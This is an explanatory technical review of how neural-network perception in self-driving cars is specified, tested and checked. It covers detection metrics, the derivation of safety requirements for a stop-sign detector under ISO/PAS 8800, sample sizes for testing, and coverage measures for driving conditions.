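# Tools for checking and testing neural networks in autonomous driving

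## Driving perception networks and the tools for checking them

A self-driving car uses its sensors to work out what is on the road around it, and neural networks now do much of that work. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes the common modular layout, in which perception identifies objects and road structures, localisation estimates the car's own position, planning chooses a manoeuvre, and control turns the manoeuvre into steering, braking and acceleration. A perception network is a neural network that turns camera or other sensor data into statements about the road, such as where the vehicles and signs are. Its errors affect the later stages. For example, if the network misses a pedestrian, the planning module cannot plan to brake for that person.

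Other systems are "end-to-end", meaning one network maps sensor data directly to driving commands. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, advised that safety standards should not encourage this design. The design leaves no separate units to examine, and retraining on slightly different data can rearrange the network's internal structure.

### Inputs, outputs and scores

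A camera image enters the network as a grid of numbers, which pass through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights, adjusting them over many labelled images until the outputs agree with the labels well enough. A leading network has hundreds of millions of weights, according to *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019), a review written with the Swedish car industry.

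A box detector takes in a whole camera frame and outputs a list of rectangles, each with a position, a class such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Other software then uses this list. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) gives the example of an adaptive cruise control system in which the detector YOLO draws boxes around the vehicles ahead and another module finds the lane boundaries. Another network takes both results and picks the box with the vehicle to follow, or a special class for "no target vehicle".

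A sign classifier has the narrower task of labeling a picture of a single sign. It outputs one score for each type of sign it was trained to recognize, so a clean photograph of an "end of no overtaking zone" sign may get a score of 100% for that type. Unless its designers add a class for "none of these", some type of sign always gets the highest score, even when the picture shows a billboard.

Borg and colleagues explain how a camera-based animal detector can fail. It can miss an animal (a false negative), which risks a collision, or raise a false alarm (a false positive), which can trigger emergency braking and a rear-end crash. Making the detector more cautious therefore does not necessarily make the car safer.

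For boxes there is also the matter of position, since a predicted box almost never matches the true one exactly. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted box and the true box, divided by the area the two cover together:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

If a true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 8,000 pixels, the union is 12,000, and the intersection over union (IoU) is 0.67. With an error of 50 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.33. A common rule counts a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

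Mean average precision (mAP) is a single score for an object detector that reflects missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. The calculation ranks each class's detections by confidence, then goes down the ranking and plots precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found so far). The area under that curve is the class's average precision, and mAP is the mean over all classes.

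The score is useful for comparing detectors but is weak evidence of safety. Within the class "pedestrian", missing a child at the kerb lowers the score as much as missing a figure on a distant pavement. In *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018) propose weighting confusions between classes by their danger, with the heaviest penalty for mistaking a pedestrian for background.

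Any such score also depends on the test images. The network needs to perform well across the car's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions (roads, weather, light, speed) in which the manufacturer intends the driving system to work. The ODD of a motorway pilot might include rain at night and exclude snow. If the test set has no rainy nights, a high mAP is no evidence that the network works in those conditions.

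### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit

People trust conventional car software largely because of how engineers build it. Engineers write requirements, refine them into a design and then into code, check each step against the one before, and test the result. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) write in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that this process needs a complete specification and an implementation that people can read, and that a neural network lacks both.

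"Identify pedestrians" is a good top-level requirement, but nobody can refine it into rules that cover a person in a wheelchair, a child in a costume and a man half hidden by a van. Rules can capture part of the category (for example, a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, which helps filter out false alarms), but examples have to supply the rest. The training set then stands in for the specification, and Salay and Czarnecki argue that it is a poor substitute. Unlike a specification, which covers every possible input, a training set contains a finite number of cases, and the dangerous ones are often the rarest.

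Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, still apply when a component can't be specified or its implementation can't be read. The standard has 83 software methods by their count, and they scored those for verification and testing by how strongly the standard recommends each. If nobody can write a specification but people can read the implementation, about half of the methods in each group still apply. With a specification and an unreadable implementation, 97% of the testing methods still apply but only 26% of the verification methods. They scored each obstacle separately, and a perception network has both, so presumably even fewer methods apply to it. An earlier analysis by Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the standard's techniques for single software units do not apply to learned components at all.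 One of these is a ban on using a variable name twice, which has no counterpart in a network.

Testers of critical code measure how much of it their tests have exercised, often with modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) found that for a neural network, MC/DC is either trivial or impractical to achieve. If the neurons apply the arctangent, there is no branching and one test case gives full coverage. If they apply ReLU, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero, every neuron is an if-then-else statement. Each extra neuron then doubles the number of combinations, so a layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 on-off patterns. Covering each neuron's two states separately takes far fewer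 tests, but Cheng and colleagues object in their metrics paper that a single neuron's activation usually has no strong connection to the whole network's result.

A traditional safety analysis looks for coding errors and broken hardware. But a perception network can run exactly as programmed, on faultless chips, and still miss a pedestrian because of its data or how it extrapolates between training examples. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a team that collects images only in sunny weather for a car that must also drive in snow. Subtler mismatches matter too. Engineers in workshops held by Borg and colleagues wanted training images to be taken with the same camera position, orientation and aperture as the car's, and even in the right country.

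The term for such a shortfall is functional insufficiency: the system cannot do enough, and causes harm although no part is broken. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, sort the weaknesses of these networks under five heads:

- poor generalisation to unfamiliar scenes
- a heavy demand for computing power, which can delay the output
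- opacity to the people who must check the network
- implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, that come with high confidence
- a lack of robustness to small changes in the input, including deliberate attacks

More or better data often helps, but Pavlitska and colleagues hold that some of these weaknesses are inherent in the architecture and harder to remove.

Manufacturers also cannot rely on road testing alone to show that a vehicle is safe. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that demonstrating a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, and a software change can require new evidence.

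Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address different safety risks. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and explicitly excludes their nominal performance (ISO, 2018). ISO 21448 covers hazards from functional insufficiencies in the specification or in the performance of the parts (ISO, 2022). ISO/PAS 8800 covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI components (ISO, 2024).

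ISO has marked all three standards for revision. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the two older standards to machine learning and shifts the focus from the implementation to the data and tooling. The paper criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming target error rates for the network, which someone must first derive from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. According to the paper, that derivation is missing for level 3 cars, which drive themselves under set conditions but can call on a human to take over.

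### nn-dependability-kit

In 2018 fortiss, the Bavarian state research institute for software, combined many of the replacement checks in an open-source toolkit, nn-dependability-kit. The kit consists of a set of metrics, a formal reasoning engine and a runtime monitor. Cheng and colleagues, who revised the accompanying paper in 2019, arrange these by four phases in the life of a network, so that each phase yields some evidence for a safety argument. Engineers used a proprietary version of the kit on a highway driving component from Audi.

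For data preparation, the kit measures scenario k-projection coverage, which is the share of all possible combinations of values from any k condition categories that appear in a data set. If k = 2 and the categories include weather and road surface, one such combination is "rainy, tarmac". The kit also has a generator that suggests which scene to collect next.

Some metrics used in training show which parts of an image the network has learned to rely on. To compute them, a program covers one patch of the image after another and records the "hot" positions, where covering the patch pushes the network's confidence below a threshold. Interpretation precision is the share of hot positions that lie on the object, and occlusion sensitivity is the share of the object that is hot. For example, if a pedestrian fills thirty pixels and five of the nine hot pixels fall on the pedestrian, interpretation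 precision is 5/9 and occlusion sensitivity is 5/30. A low interpretation precision suggests that the network recognises the object by its surroundings. Another metric, based on neuron activation patterns, checks whether images of the same kind activate similar numbers of neurons.

The testing phase uses neuron k-projection coverage, which applies the same counting to neurons in a chosen layer, and perturbation loss, which measures the drop in confidence when the program adds haze, noise or other disturbances to an image. Cheng and colleagues also place the reasoning engine in this phase, for cases where the desired behaviour can be specified formally. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) puts it under training and validation instead. In operation, the runtime monitor compares the network's current activation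 pattern with those recorded from the training data and warns if none match.

Some projects can't use every part of the kit. Sahu and colleagues applied it to retinal scans and to cameras in road tunnels, but they did not run the reasoning engine in either case because the developers did not understand the learned features well enough to write down a property worth proving. They also skipped scenario coverage for the scans, which had few labels.

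The toolkit is still available but shows little sign of recent upkeep. In May 2024 the *nn-dependability-kit* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, listed 25 open issues and dated the last change to the repository to more than a year before. The index had last read the repository about a year earlier, so it may have missed later changes. In November 2026 fortiss' *Software* page still listed the kit among the institute's reference tools and noted that they were research prototypes. The repository's own guide, *nn-dependability-kit*, warns that the verifier may not cope with very deep networks and that a free solver it relies on can crash, and recommends a commercial solver for industrial use. fortiss' *Open source toolbox to support safety engineering of neural networks* describes code built on PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, and says users can adapt most of it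 to other frameworks. An engineer starting now would do better to use the kit as an overview of the checks than as finished software.

The kit has no driving simulator, but the list of tool families below also includes closed-loop simulation, in which the network's outputs steer a virtual vehicle and so change the images the network receives next. Under "access", "outputs" means that the tester can feed in images and read the results, and "weights" means that the tester can also inspect the network's neurons. The forms of result are not interchangeable. A data set can reach 100% coverage even if the network gets every image in it wrong, and a proof holds only for the specified property.

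| Tool family | Question | Access | Form of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data coverage measures | Does the data set contain the driving conditions of the ODD, and their combinations? | Data, with condition labels; no network | A percentage, and a suggestion for the next scene to collect |
| Coverage criteria inside the network | How much of the network's internal behaviour do the tests trigger? | Data and weights | A percentage |
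| Image perturbation tests | How much worse do the outputs get under haze, noise or a change of brightness? | Data and outputs; weights for some deliberate attacks | A percentage lost, and altered images that serve as counterexamples |
| Formal verifiers | Can any input in a stated set lead to a forbidden output? | Weights, and a formal property | A proof, a counterexample or no answer |
| Closed-loop simulation | Does the car stay safe when the network's outputs steer it? | Outputs, with the driving software and a simulator | A pass or fail for each scenario; a failed run is a counterexample |
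| Runtime monitors | Should the car trust this output now? | Outputs; for activation monitors, also weights and training data | An alarm |

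## Deriving testable requirements from a vehicle safety goal

Before engineers can use any of these tools, they need numerical requirements for the network. A goal for the whole car, such as "stop at stop signs", doesn't specify how well one network must perform. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows step by step how to derive requirements for a stop-sign detector from such a goal. BSI, the British standards body, published it as a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800. In the system it describes, a camera sends frames to a network, which draws a box around each sign and labels it. An object database tracks the signs from frame to frame, and a decision component chooses what the car does.

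### From missed signs to missed frames

Safety engineers start by deciding how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They divide that number by how many stop signs the car will encounter over that distance, which gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. Hawkins gives no figures for this step, but if the car may miss one sign per 1,000 miles and encounters 100, for example, the permitted probability is 1%.

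The camera takes many frames of each sign, so the system architect specifies how many of them must contain a detection for the car to respond safely. The car's top speed and worst-case braking determine how far away it must detect the sign. Hawkins derives Safety Requirement 1 (SR1) from this analysis: the network must correctly detect and locate stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres.

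The 80-metre distance looks reasonable. A car travelling at about 64 km/h can stop within it by braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared. At a steady 50 km/h, the car covers the 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, and a camera running at ten frames a second takes about 58 frames in that time.

The 95% is harder to justify, because a network with that per-frame rate could miss almost no signs or one in twenty. If errors in successive frames were independent, the network would miss a sign in ten consecutive frames with a probability of 0.05^10, or about 10^-13. But suppose the network finds 95 signs out of 100 in every frame and never finds the other five, because they are faded or half hidden by a hedge. It would still meet SR1, but the car would miss five signs per 1,000 miles, where the example above permits one.

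Real errors cluster across successive images of the same object. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested a sign classifier on series of ten images, each showing one physical sign as a car approached it. The classifier got 7.89% of single images wrong. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over ten images would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time, but it was wrong 3.69% of the time. Some of this correlation comes from the test design, which added artificial rain, dirt and other defects and kept most of them constant through a series, but rain and a dirty lens also persist on a real approach. Multiplying the single-image uncertainties, as one would for independent errors, gave highly overconfident estimates.

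*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) carries out such a derivation with measured figures. The hazard is a stopped car ahead of a vehicle travelling at up to 40 km/h, whose network detects objects in laser-scanner data at ten frames a second. Physics and simulation showed that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, can cause a crash. The tracking software loses a car only after nine missed frames in a row, so for such an interruption to occur, the network must miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames of an approach that lasts at most 55.

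The network missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Salay and colleagues raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0% to allow for sampling error at 99% confidence. The binomial formula then gives an upper bound of about one crash in 10,000 encounters. They assume an encounter every 500 metres, so the bound is roughly one crash in 5,000 km. This bound is deliberately pessimistic because it treats every approach with 14 missed frames as a crash. Nearly 90% of the calculated risk comes from crowded scenes, where the measured miss rate was slightly lower but the sample was tiny.

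The calculation also assumes that misses in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for errors caused by rain and for typical cars. It fails for a car with an odd shape or a reflective surface, because a network that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. The risk per encounter is then close to the risk per frame, and the bound of one in 10,000 no longer holds.

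A better SR1 would set a rate per sign. For example, it could require that in at least 99% of approaches, the network detects the sign in enough frames before the car reaches its braking distance. Specifying enough frames requires the number of detections the decision component needs, which Hawkins' derivation includes but SR1 leaves out.

### False detections and position

Safety Requirement 2 (SR2) covers false detections. When there is no stop sign on the planned path, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means that the network must correctly report no stop sign in more than 99% of such frames. Read literally, however, the requirement forbids only a false-detection probability above 99%, so a network that falsely reports a stop sign in 98% of these frames would pass. Testers need an explicit rate, such as "a false detection in fewer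 than 1% of frames without a stop sign".

At ten frames a second, even a 1% false detection rate allows 360 false detections an hour, so the decision component has to filter them, by waiting for several detections or by checking a map. Waiting helps with errors that come and go between frames, but does little against an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in every frame.

Safety Requirement 3 (SR3) requires the system to detect stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. If the system misplaces a sign, it can associate the sign with the wrong road. For example, a car on the motorway might brake for a sign meant for vehicles leaving it. Unlike SR1, SR3 has no percentage, so taken literally it is violated if the system places even one sign 1.3 metres off. No finite set of test images could show that this never happens.

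### One score for three requirements

Hawkins then translates the three requirements into terms a machine-learning team can use while building the network. Machine Learning Requirement 1 (MLR1) is a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 in detecting a stop sign. MLR1 represents SR1, SR2 and SR3 together because mAP combines all three kinds of error. Hawkins notes that the threshold must be justified by showing that it satisfies all three requirements.

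That will be difficult, because the score lets a good result on one requirement pay for a bad result on another. Take two detectors whose precision stays constant up to the highest recall they reach, so that average precision is simply the product of the two:

| Detector | Signs found (recall) | Detections that are correct (precision) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 94% | 0.902 |
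| B | 91% | 99% | 0.901 |

Both detectors pass MLR1. Detector B passes even though it misses 9% of the signs, almost double what SR1 permits, because it makes fewer false detections. Average precision also summarises a detector's behaviour over a range of confidence thresholds, whereas the car uses only one.

mAP measures position by intersection over union (IoU) in the image, whereas SR3 measures it in metres on the road. Hawkins asks for a check that an IoU low enough to violate the mAP limit also violates SR3. A safety argument needs the converse, that every violation of SR3 produces a low IoU, but this does not hold in general. A predicted box centred on the sign but 10% too small in width and height has an IoU of 0.81, which most tests would accept. If the car judges distance by apparent size, it will place a sign that is 80 metres away at 89 metres. By contrast, if a sign is 0.9 metres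 wide, a box shifted half a metre sideways satisfies SR3 but has an IoU of only 0.29.

MLR1 does not specify an IoU threshold or a method for calculating mAP either. *USC* (2022) cites surveys that found more than ten variants of the mAP calculation, so two laboratories could test the same network on the same images and disagree about whether it reaches 0.90.

Machine Learning Requirement 2 (MLR2) applies the same score to difficult conditions. It lists six features: rain and fog (four levels each), glare (none or one of three angles), ambient light (three levels), and how much of the sign is hidden and how much is damaged (three levels each). That makes 1,728 combinations, some of which can't occur. MLR2 does not specify whether the network must reach 0.90 in every combination or only on average. A network could meet an average by doing well on easy daylight images and badly on dark, foggy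 ones. Testers also need measurable definitions of "low", "medium" and "high" rain to agree on a result.

A safety requirement is better written as separate limits on misses, false detections and position error. Developers can still use mAP to compare candidate networks during development.

### Scores that weight errors by danger

Several research groups have tried to repair the score itself, so that a missed car directly ahead costs more than one driving away. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, calculate a criticality between 0 and 1 for each object. It depends on the object's distance, how close it will come if both vehicles keep their present velocity, and how soon. Each of these quantities, x, has a limit Z beyond which it no longer matters:

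κ(x) = max(0, 1 − x²/Z²)

The three values combine as

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_distance)(1 − κ_closest approach)(1 − κ_time)

With limits of 20 metres for distance, 20 metres for passing distance and 8 seconds for time, a car 10 metres away that will pass within 5 metres in 2 seconds has a criticality of 0.999. A car 18 metres away and receding has a criticality of 0.19. Ceccarelli and Montecchi recalculate recall and precision using these values as weights instead of simple counts. Safety-weighted recall falls most when the detector misses a critical object, and reliability-weighted precision falls most when it reports one that isn't there. A "critical average precision" combines the two.

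One study scored nine detectors on the cars in nuScenes, a public driving data set, under 1,500 combinations of limits. The ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations when a detection had to lie within half a metre of the true position, and in 1,425 when the tolerance was 4 metres. Some of these changes were slight. In one case, the new top detector scored 0.7903 and the old one 0.7895. The result also depends on limits that the user must choose and justify.

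*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines a safety score that penalises missed objects more heavily in fast scenes. In one test, the detector YOLOv3 had a precision of 0.82 and a safety score of 0.14. Some gap is expected because precision doesn't count missed objects. *EPSM* (2025) covers lane detection as well as object detection.

A weighted score is better only if it predicts crashes better, and a few groups have begun to check this. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compares ordinary and distance-weighted scores with the number of collisions in the CARLA driving simulator. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares collision rates in simulation with its own score, which focuses on errors such as a box that fails to cover the side of an obstacle that faces the car.

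Weights based on collision geometry would not suit the stop-sign detector, because missing a stop sign risks a collision with crossing traffic, and that risk has little to do with how close the car passes to the post. The approach of Salay and colleagues transfers more easily. They count only the errors that can lead to the hazard in question, in their case a missed car directly ahead.

### How much testing a requirement costs

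If a network's true miss rate is p, it gets through N independent test frames without a miss with probability (1 − p)^N. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs an N large enough to bring this probability down to 5%. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) shows that for small p, N is about −ln(0.05)/p, or 3/p.

| Miss rate to rule out | Frames needed with no misses | Frames needed with one miss |
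|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million |

These are minimums, and a good network can easily fail such a test. A network with half the permitted miss rate passes the no-miss version only about 22% of the time, so a developer who wants a realistic chance of passing needs either a much better network or a larger test that allows some misses.

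The 59 frames for SR1 have to be independent, which in practice means they must show 59 different signs. Hawkins' data set has about 52,000 images from German roads in 43 classes. This matches the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) present in *Man vs. Computer*. The benchmark has 51,840 images, with 30 of each physical sign, so it contains only 1,728 signs, or about 40 per class. If this is the set in the use case, an average class has too few signs for even the easiest row of the table. Its images are also cropped closely around a sign, so they could not be used to measure how often the network detects stop signs on an empty road.

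Testing the whole car against fatal accidents requires a far larger test. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) repeats a widely cited estimate of 6.62 billion test kilometres, which goes back to the German engineers Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner. German motorways had one fatal accident per 662 million km. By the rule above, driving about three times that distance without a fatal accident would be enough, but a car would have to be about 4.3 times as safe as present traffic to have an even chance of doing so. Wachenfeld and Winner assumed a car twice as safe. Such a car must drive ten times the 662 million km to have an even chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that it is no worse than present traffic, and it would probably have about five fatal accidents on the way. A hundred cars driving at 100 km/h day and night would need 76 years to cover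 that distance. The hundreds of millions of kilometres that Lambertenghi and colleagues mention are at the low end of such estimates.

This explains the interest in evidence about components. Salay and colleagues needed only 1,546 labelled frames for their bound, because the rest of their argument relied on physics, simulation and assumptions about traffic. Component tests can also focus on conditions that a test fleet rarely encounters, and when one fails, engineers can identify something to fix. After retraining, they need to recalculate only the per-frame results, because the analysis of braking and traffic still holds.

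But frames alone cannot replace the kilometres. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that directly proving perception safe enough with respect to fatal accidents would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames in the best case. Labelling them would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. If a car had two independent networks, either of which could detect a hazard alone, the number would fall to about 52 million, because each network could be much less reliable than the pair. But in their experiments on handwritten letters and small photographs, the errors of paired networks had correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, even with different training data and architectures. A correlation of 0.01 would already limit the saving to a factor of 100, and proving that the correlation is low enough for the full saving takes about as many frames as the direct proof.

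## Checking that the data covers the driving conditions

The stop-sign use case lists six conditions, including rain and fog, under which the network has to maintain its score. Before anyone runs the network, coverage measures compare the data set with a list of the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD) and count those missing from the data.

### Turning conditions into categories

To count conditions, engineers divide them into categories with a few values each. In their toolkit paper, Cheng and colleagues do this for the A9 motorway near Munich with five categories:

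- weather: cloudy, rainy, sunny
- time of day: day, night
- lane: inner, outer
- curvature: straight, bending left, bending right
- road surface: dry, wet

Every image then falls into one of 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 classes, such as "rainy, night, inner lane, straight, wet". Cheng and colleagues have six photographs of the same stretch of road, each in a different class, so the photographs cover 6/72, or 8.3%, of the classes.

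A team could collect the other 66 classes, but a realistic list of conditions is much longer. Cheng and colleagues estimate that it has 40 categories. With just two values per category, there would be 2^40 classes, or about 1.1 trillion. Recording one image of each class would take about 35,000 years at one image per second.

Some conditions, such as the intensity of rain, vary continuously. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews measures that avoid dividing such conditions into categories. One measure draws the smallest convex shape around all the samples and treats everything inside as covered, so a new sample in an empty region inside the shape doesn't raise the score. Categories are cruder, but they show which condition is missing.

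### Counting pairs of conditions

Scenario k-projection coverage sets a target that a team can reach, because it looks at only k categories at a time:

k-projection coverage = combinations found in the data / combinations that are possible

Both counts run over every choice of k categories. For k = 2, the data must contain every pair of values from two different categories. If no pair is impossible, the denominator is the sum of |Cᵢ| × |Cⱼ| over all pairs of categories, where |Cᵢ| is the number of values in category i. For the A9 example this gives:

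- weather with each of the other four: 6 + 6 + 9 + 6 = 27
- time of day with lane, curvature and surface: 4 + 6 + 4 = 14
- lane with curvature and surface: 6 + 4 = 10
- curvature with surface: 6

There are 57 possible pairs. The six photographs contain ten pairs each, but 28 of those 60 are repeats, so the data set covers 32 of the 57 pairs, or 56%. Covering every pair takes at least nine images, because weather and curvature form nine pairs and an image can show only one of them. Nine well-chosen images are enough.

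Software testers call this approach combinatorial testing. Their basic tool is the covering array of strength k, a table with one test case per row in which every combination of values from any k categories appears in at least one row. A data set with full k-projection coverage is such an array, usually with many redundant rows.

The case for testing small combinations comes from ordinary software. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90% of failures. This may not carry over to neural networks, where rain, distance and a dirty lens may gradually add up to a failure. Still, the method has proved useful for driving. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch used it in *Leveraging Combinatorial Testing for Safety-Critical Computer Vision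 Datasets* (2020) to design image test sets and decide what data to collect next. *ComOpT* (2021) applied it to simulated traffic and found scenarios in which Baidu's Apollo driving software hit pedestrians crossing the road.

Forty two-valued categories have 3,120 pairs of values, but nine images, one for each row of a covering array, can cover them all. Nine images are too few to test a detector before release, so 100% pair coverage is a minimum and is little evidence that a data set is large enough.

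### Choosing the next image

The toolkit also proposes which scene to record next. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, express this choice as an optimisation problem whose variables are all 0 or 1. Every value of every category has a variable, and exactly one per category must be 1, so a solution describes one image. Every missing pair has a further variable z, which depends on the variables x and y of its two values:

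0 ≤ x + y − 2z ≤ 1

If the image has both values, x + y is 2 and z must be 1. Otherwise z must be 0. The solver maximises the sum of all the z variables, which is the number of new pairs.

For the A9 data, it proposes an image of a dry right-hand bend on a cloudy night, seen from the inner lane. Seven of the ten pairs in that image are new, so adding it raises coverage from 32/57 to 39/57.

Engineers can add rules that exclude impossible scenes. The rule

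0 ≤ sunny + night ≤ 1

stops the solver from asking for sunshine at night. It also makes one pair impossible, so by the 2018 definition the denominator falls from 57 to 56. Such rules need some care. With this one in place, a clear night fits none of the three weather values, and someone will probably label it "cloudy".

In a trial with the CARLA simulator, Cheng and colleagues began with five random images for a detector of vehicles ahead. Their six categories had 69 possible pairs, and the solver covered them all with six more images. The solver picks the best single image each time, so the final set may not be the smallest possible.

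Finding the smallest test set is hard in general, although for single values (k = 1) a simple procedure finds it in polynomial time. For triples, Cheng and colleagues proved that even deciding whether one new image can raise coverage to a given level is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of logical clauses with three variables each. They turn each clause into an image containing the one triple of values that would make the clause false. An image that adds a new triple for every choice of three categories then corresponds to a solution. For pairs, they noted that the difficulty of finding the smallest test set was an open question. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, calls the covering-array problem as a whole NP-hard.

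Rules also make it harder to calculate the coverage itself. For full combinations, the denominator is the number of scenes that satisfy all the rules, and counting them exactly is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. For pairs or triples, a program only needs to check each combination separately to see whether the rules permit it. There are few enough of these: 20 categories with three values each have about 3.5 billion classes but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (The paper gives 10,260 triples, having multiplied by 9 instead of 27.)

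### Weights for important conditions

Plain coverage counts a pair as covered after one image. In the quantitative version, engineers give each value a weight, and the number of images a pair needs is the product of its two weights:

weighted coverage = Σ min(images found, images required) / Σ images required

If rain has weight 3, night has weight 2 and everything else has weight 1, the data set needs six images of rainy nights, and the denominator for the A9 example rises from 57 to 87. A seventh image of a rainy night doesn't increase the coverage score, so a team can't make up for missing conditions by collecting more of what it already has. But six consecutive frames from one drive on a rainy night count as much as images from six different nights, so a team can unintentionally meet the requirement with nearly identical images.

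### The data for the stop-sign detector

Hawkins derives five data requirements (DR1 to DR5) for the stop-sign network and describes how the team checks each one.

| Requirement | Check in the use case |
|---|---|
| DR1: images sufficiently representative of those from the car's camera | The team used a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| DR2: only signs found on UK roads | The images come from Germany; the team removed signs that do not apply in the UK |
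| DR3: each box contains the whole sign, even if part of it is hidden | The team trained its labellers and checked random samples |
| DR4: equal numbers of images for every sign in the UK regulations | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs |
| DR5: images for each viable combination of the six features | The team found too little heavy rain and added synthetic images |

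Some of these checks do not meet the requirement. Removing German signs does not add the missing British ones, and UK regulations define hundreds of signs, while the data set has 43 classes. Combinatorial measures could help when moving between countries. Kuhn's *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* describes using them to judge whether a model will transfer to new surroundings and to pick retraining samples that close the gap.

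DR5 is by far the most demanding. The six features can combine in 1,728 ways, and Hawkins wants the features present for all classes of sign. Split equally among the classes, 52,000 images come to about 1,200 per class, too few to cover all 1,728 combinations even if every image showed a different one. If the images come from the German benchmark they resemble, coverage is even worse, because all the images of one physical sign come from a single approach to it, during which the rain hardly changes.

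Pair coverage would require only 183 combinations and triple coverage 847, before excluding any that can't occur. Covering all the pairs would take at least 16 images per class, and covering all the triples at least 64. A determined team could meet a requirement to cover every viable triple, whereas DR5 as written mostly encourages teams to fill the gaps artificially.

Hawkins' team filled the gaps artificially, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. It then inspected random samples of the AI-generated images to confirm that they were relevant and accurate. This meets the wording of DR5, which doesn't restrict where the samples come from. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues at Bosch, who also use synthetic data to close coverage gaps, point out that collecting real data depends on chance and can be dangerous in safety-critical situations.

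But a synthetic image tests the network on the generator's version of rain. If the same generator supplies both the training and the verification images, the network may learn to handle that version and pass the test without handling real rain any better. Simulated scenes can also contain a different mix of traffic from real roads. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared traffic situations in CARLA with those in Argoverse, a set of real recordings, and found that the simulated data was not representative of the recordings. Testers should therefore report two coverage figures, one for real photographs alone and one that includes synthetic images. Heavy rain would then appear as a gap in the first figure, and readers could decide how much to trust the second.

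### What 100% coverage leaves out

A coverage score covers only the listed conditions. The A9 categories include no snow, tunnels or roadworks, so a data set without any of these can still reach 100%. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by De Gelder and colleagues that partly address this. The first measures how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover, and the second measures how much of the recorded driving fits the catalogue of categories. If 5% of the recordings fit no category, the catalogue is incomplete. The second measure can't reveal conditions that the test fleet never encountered.

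Checks of driving conditions can easily omit location. In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 647 papers that present real-world driving data sets, which together cover nearly 50 countries. Yet most research relies on three data sets from a few cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore. When Yoo and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5, a recent driving model, on recordings from India and from bad weather in northern Europe, it misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users had priority. They give examples of these failures but no failure rates.

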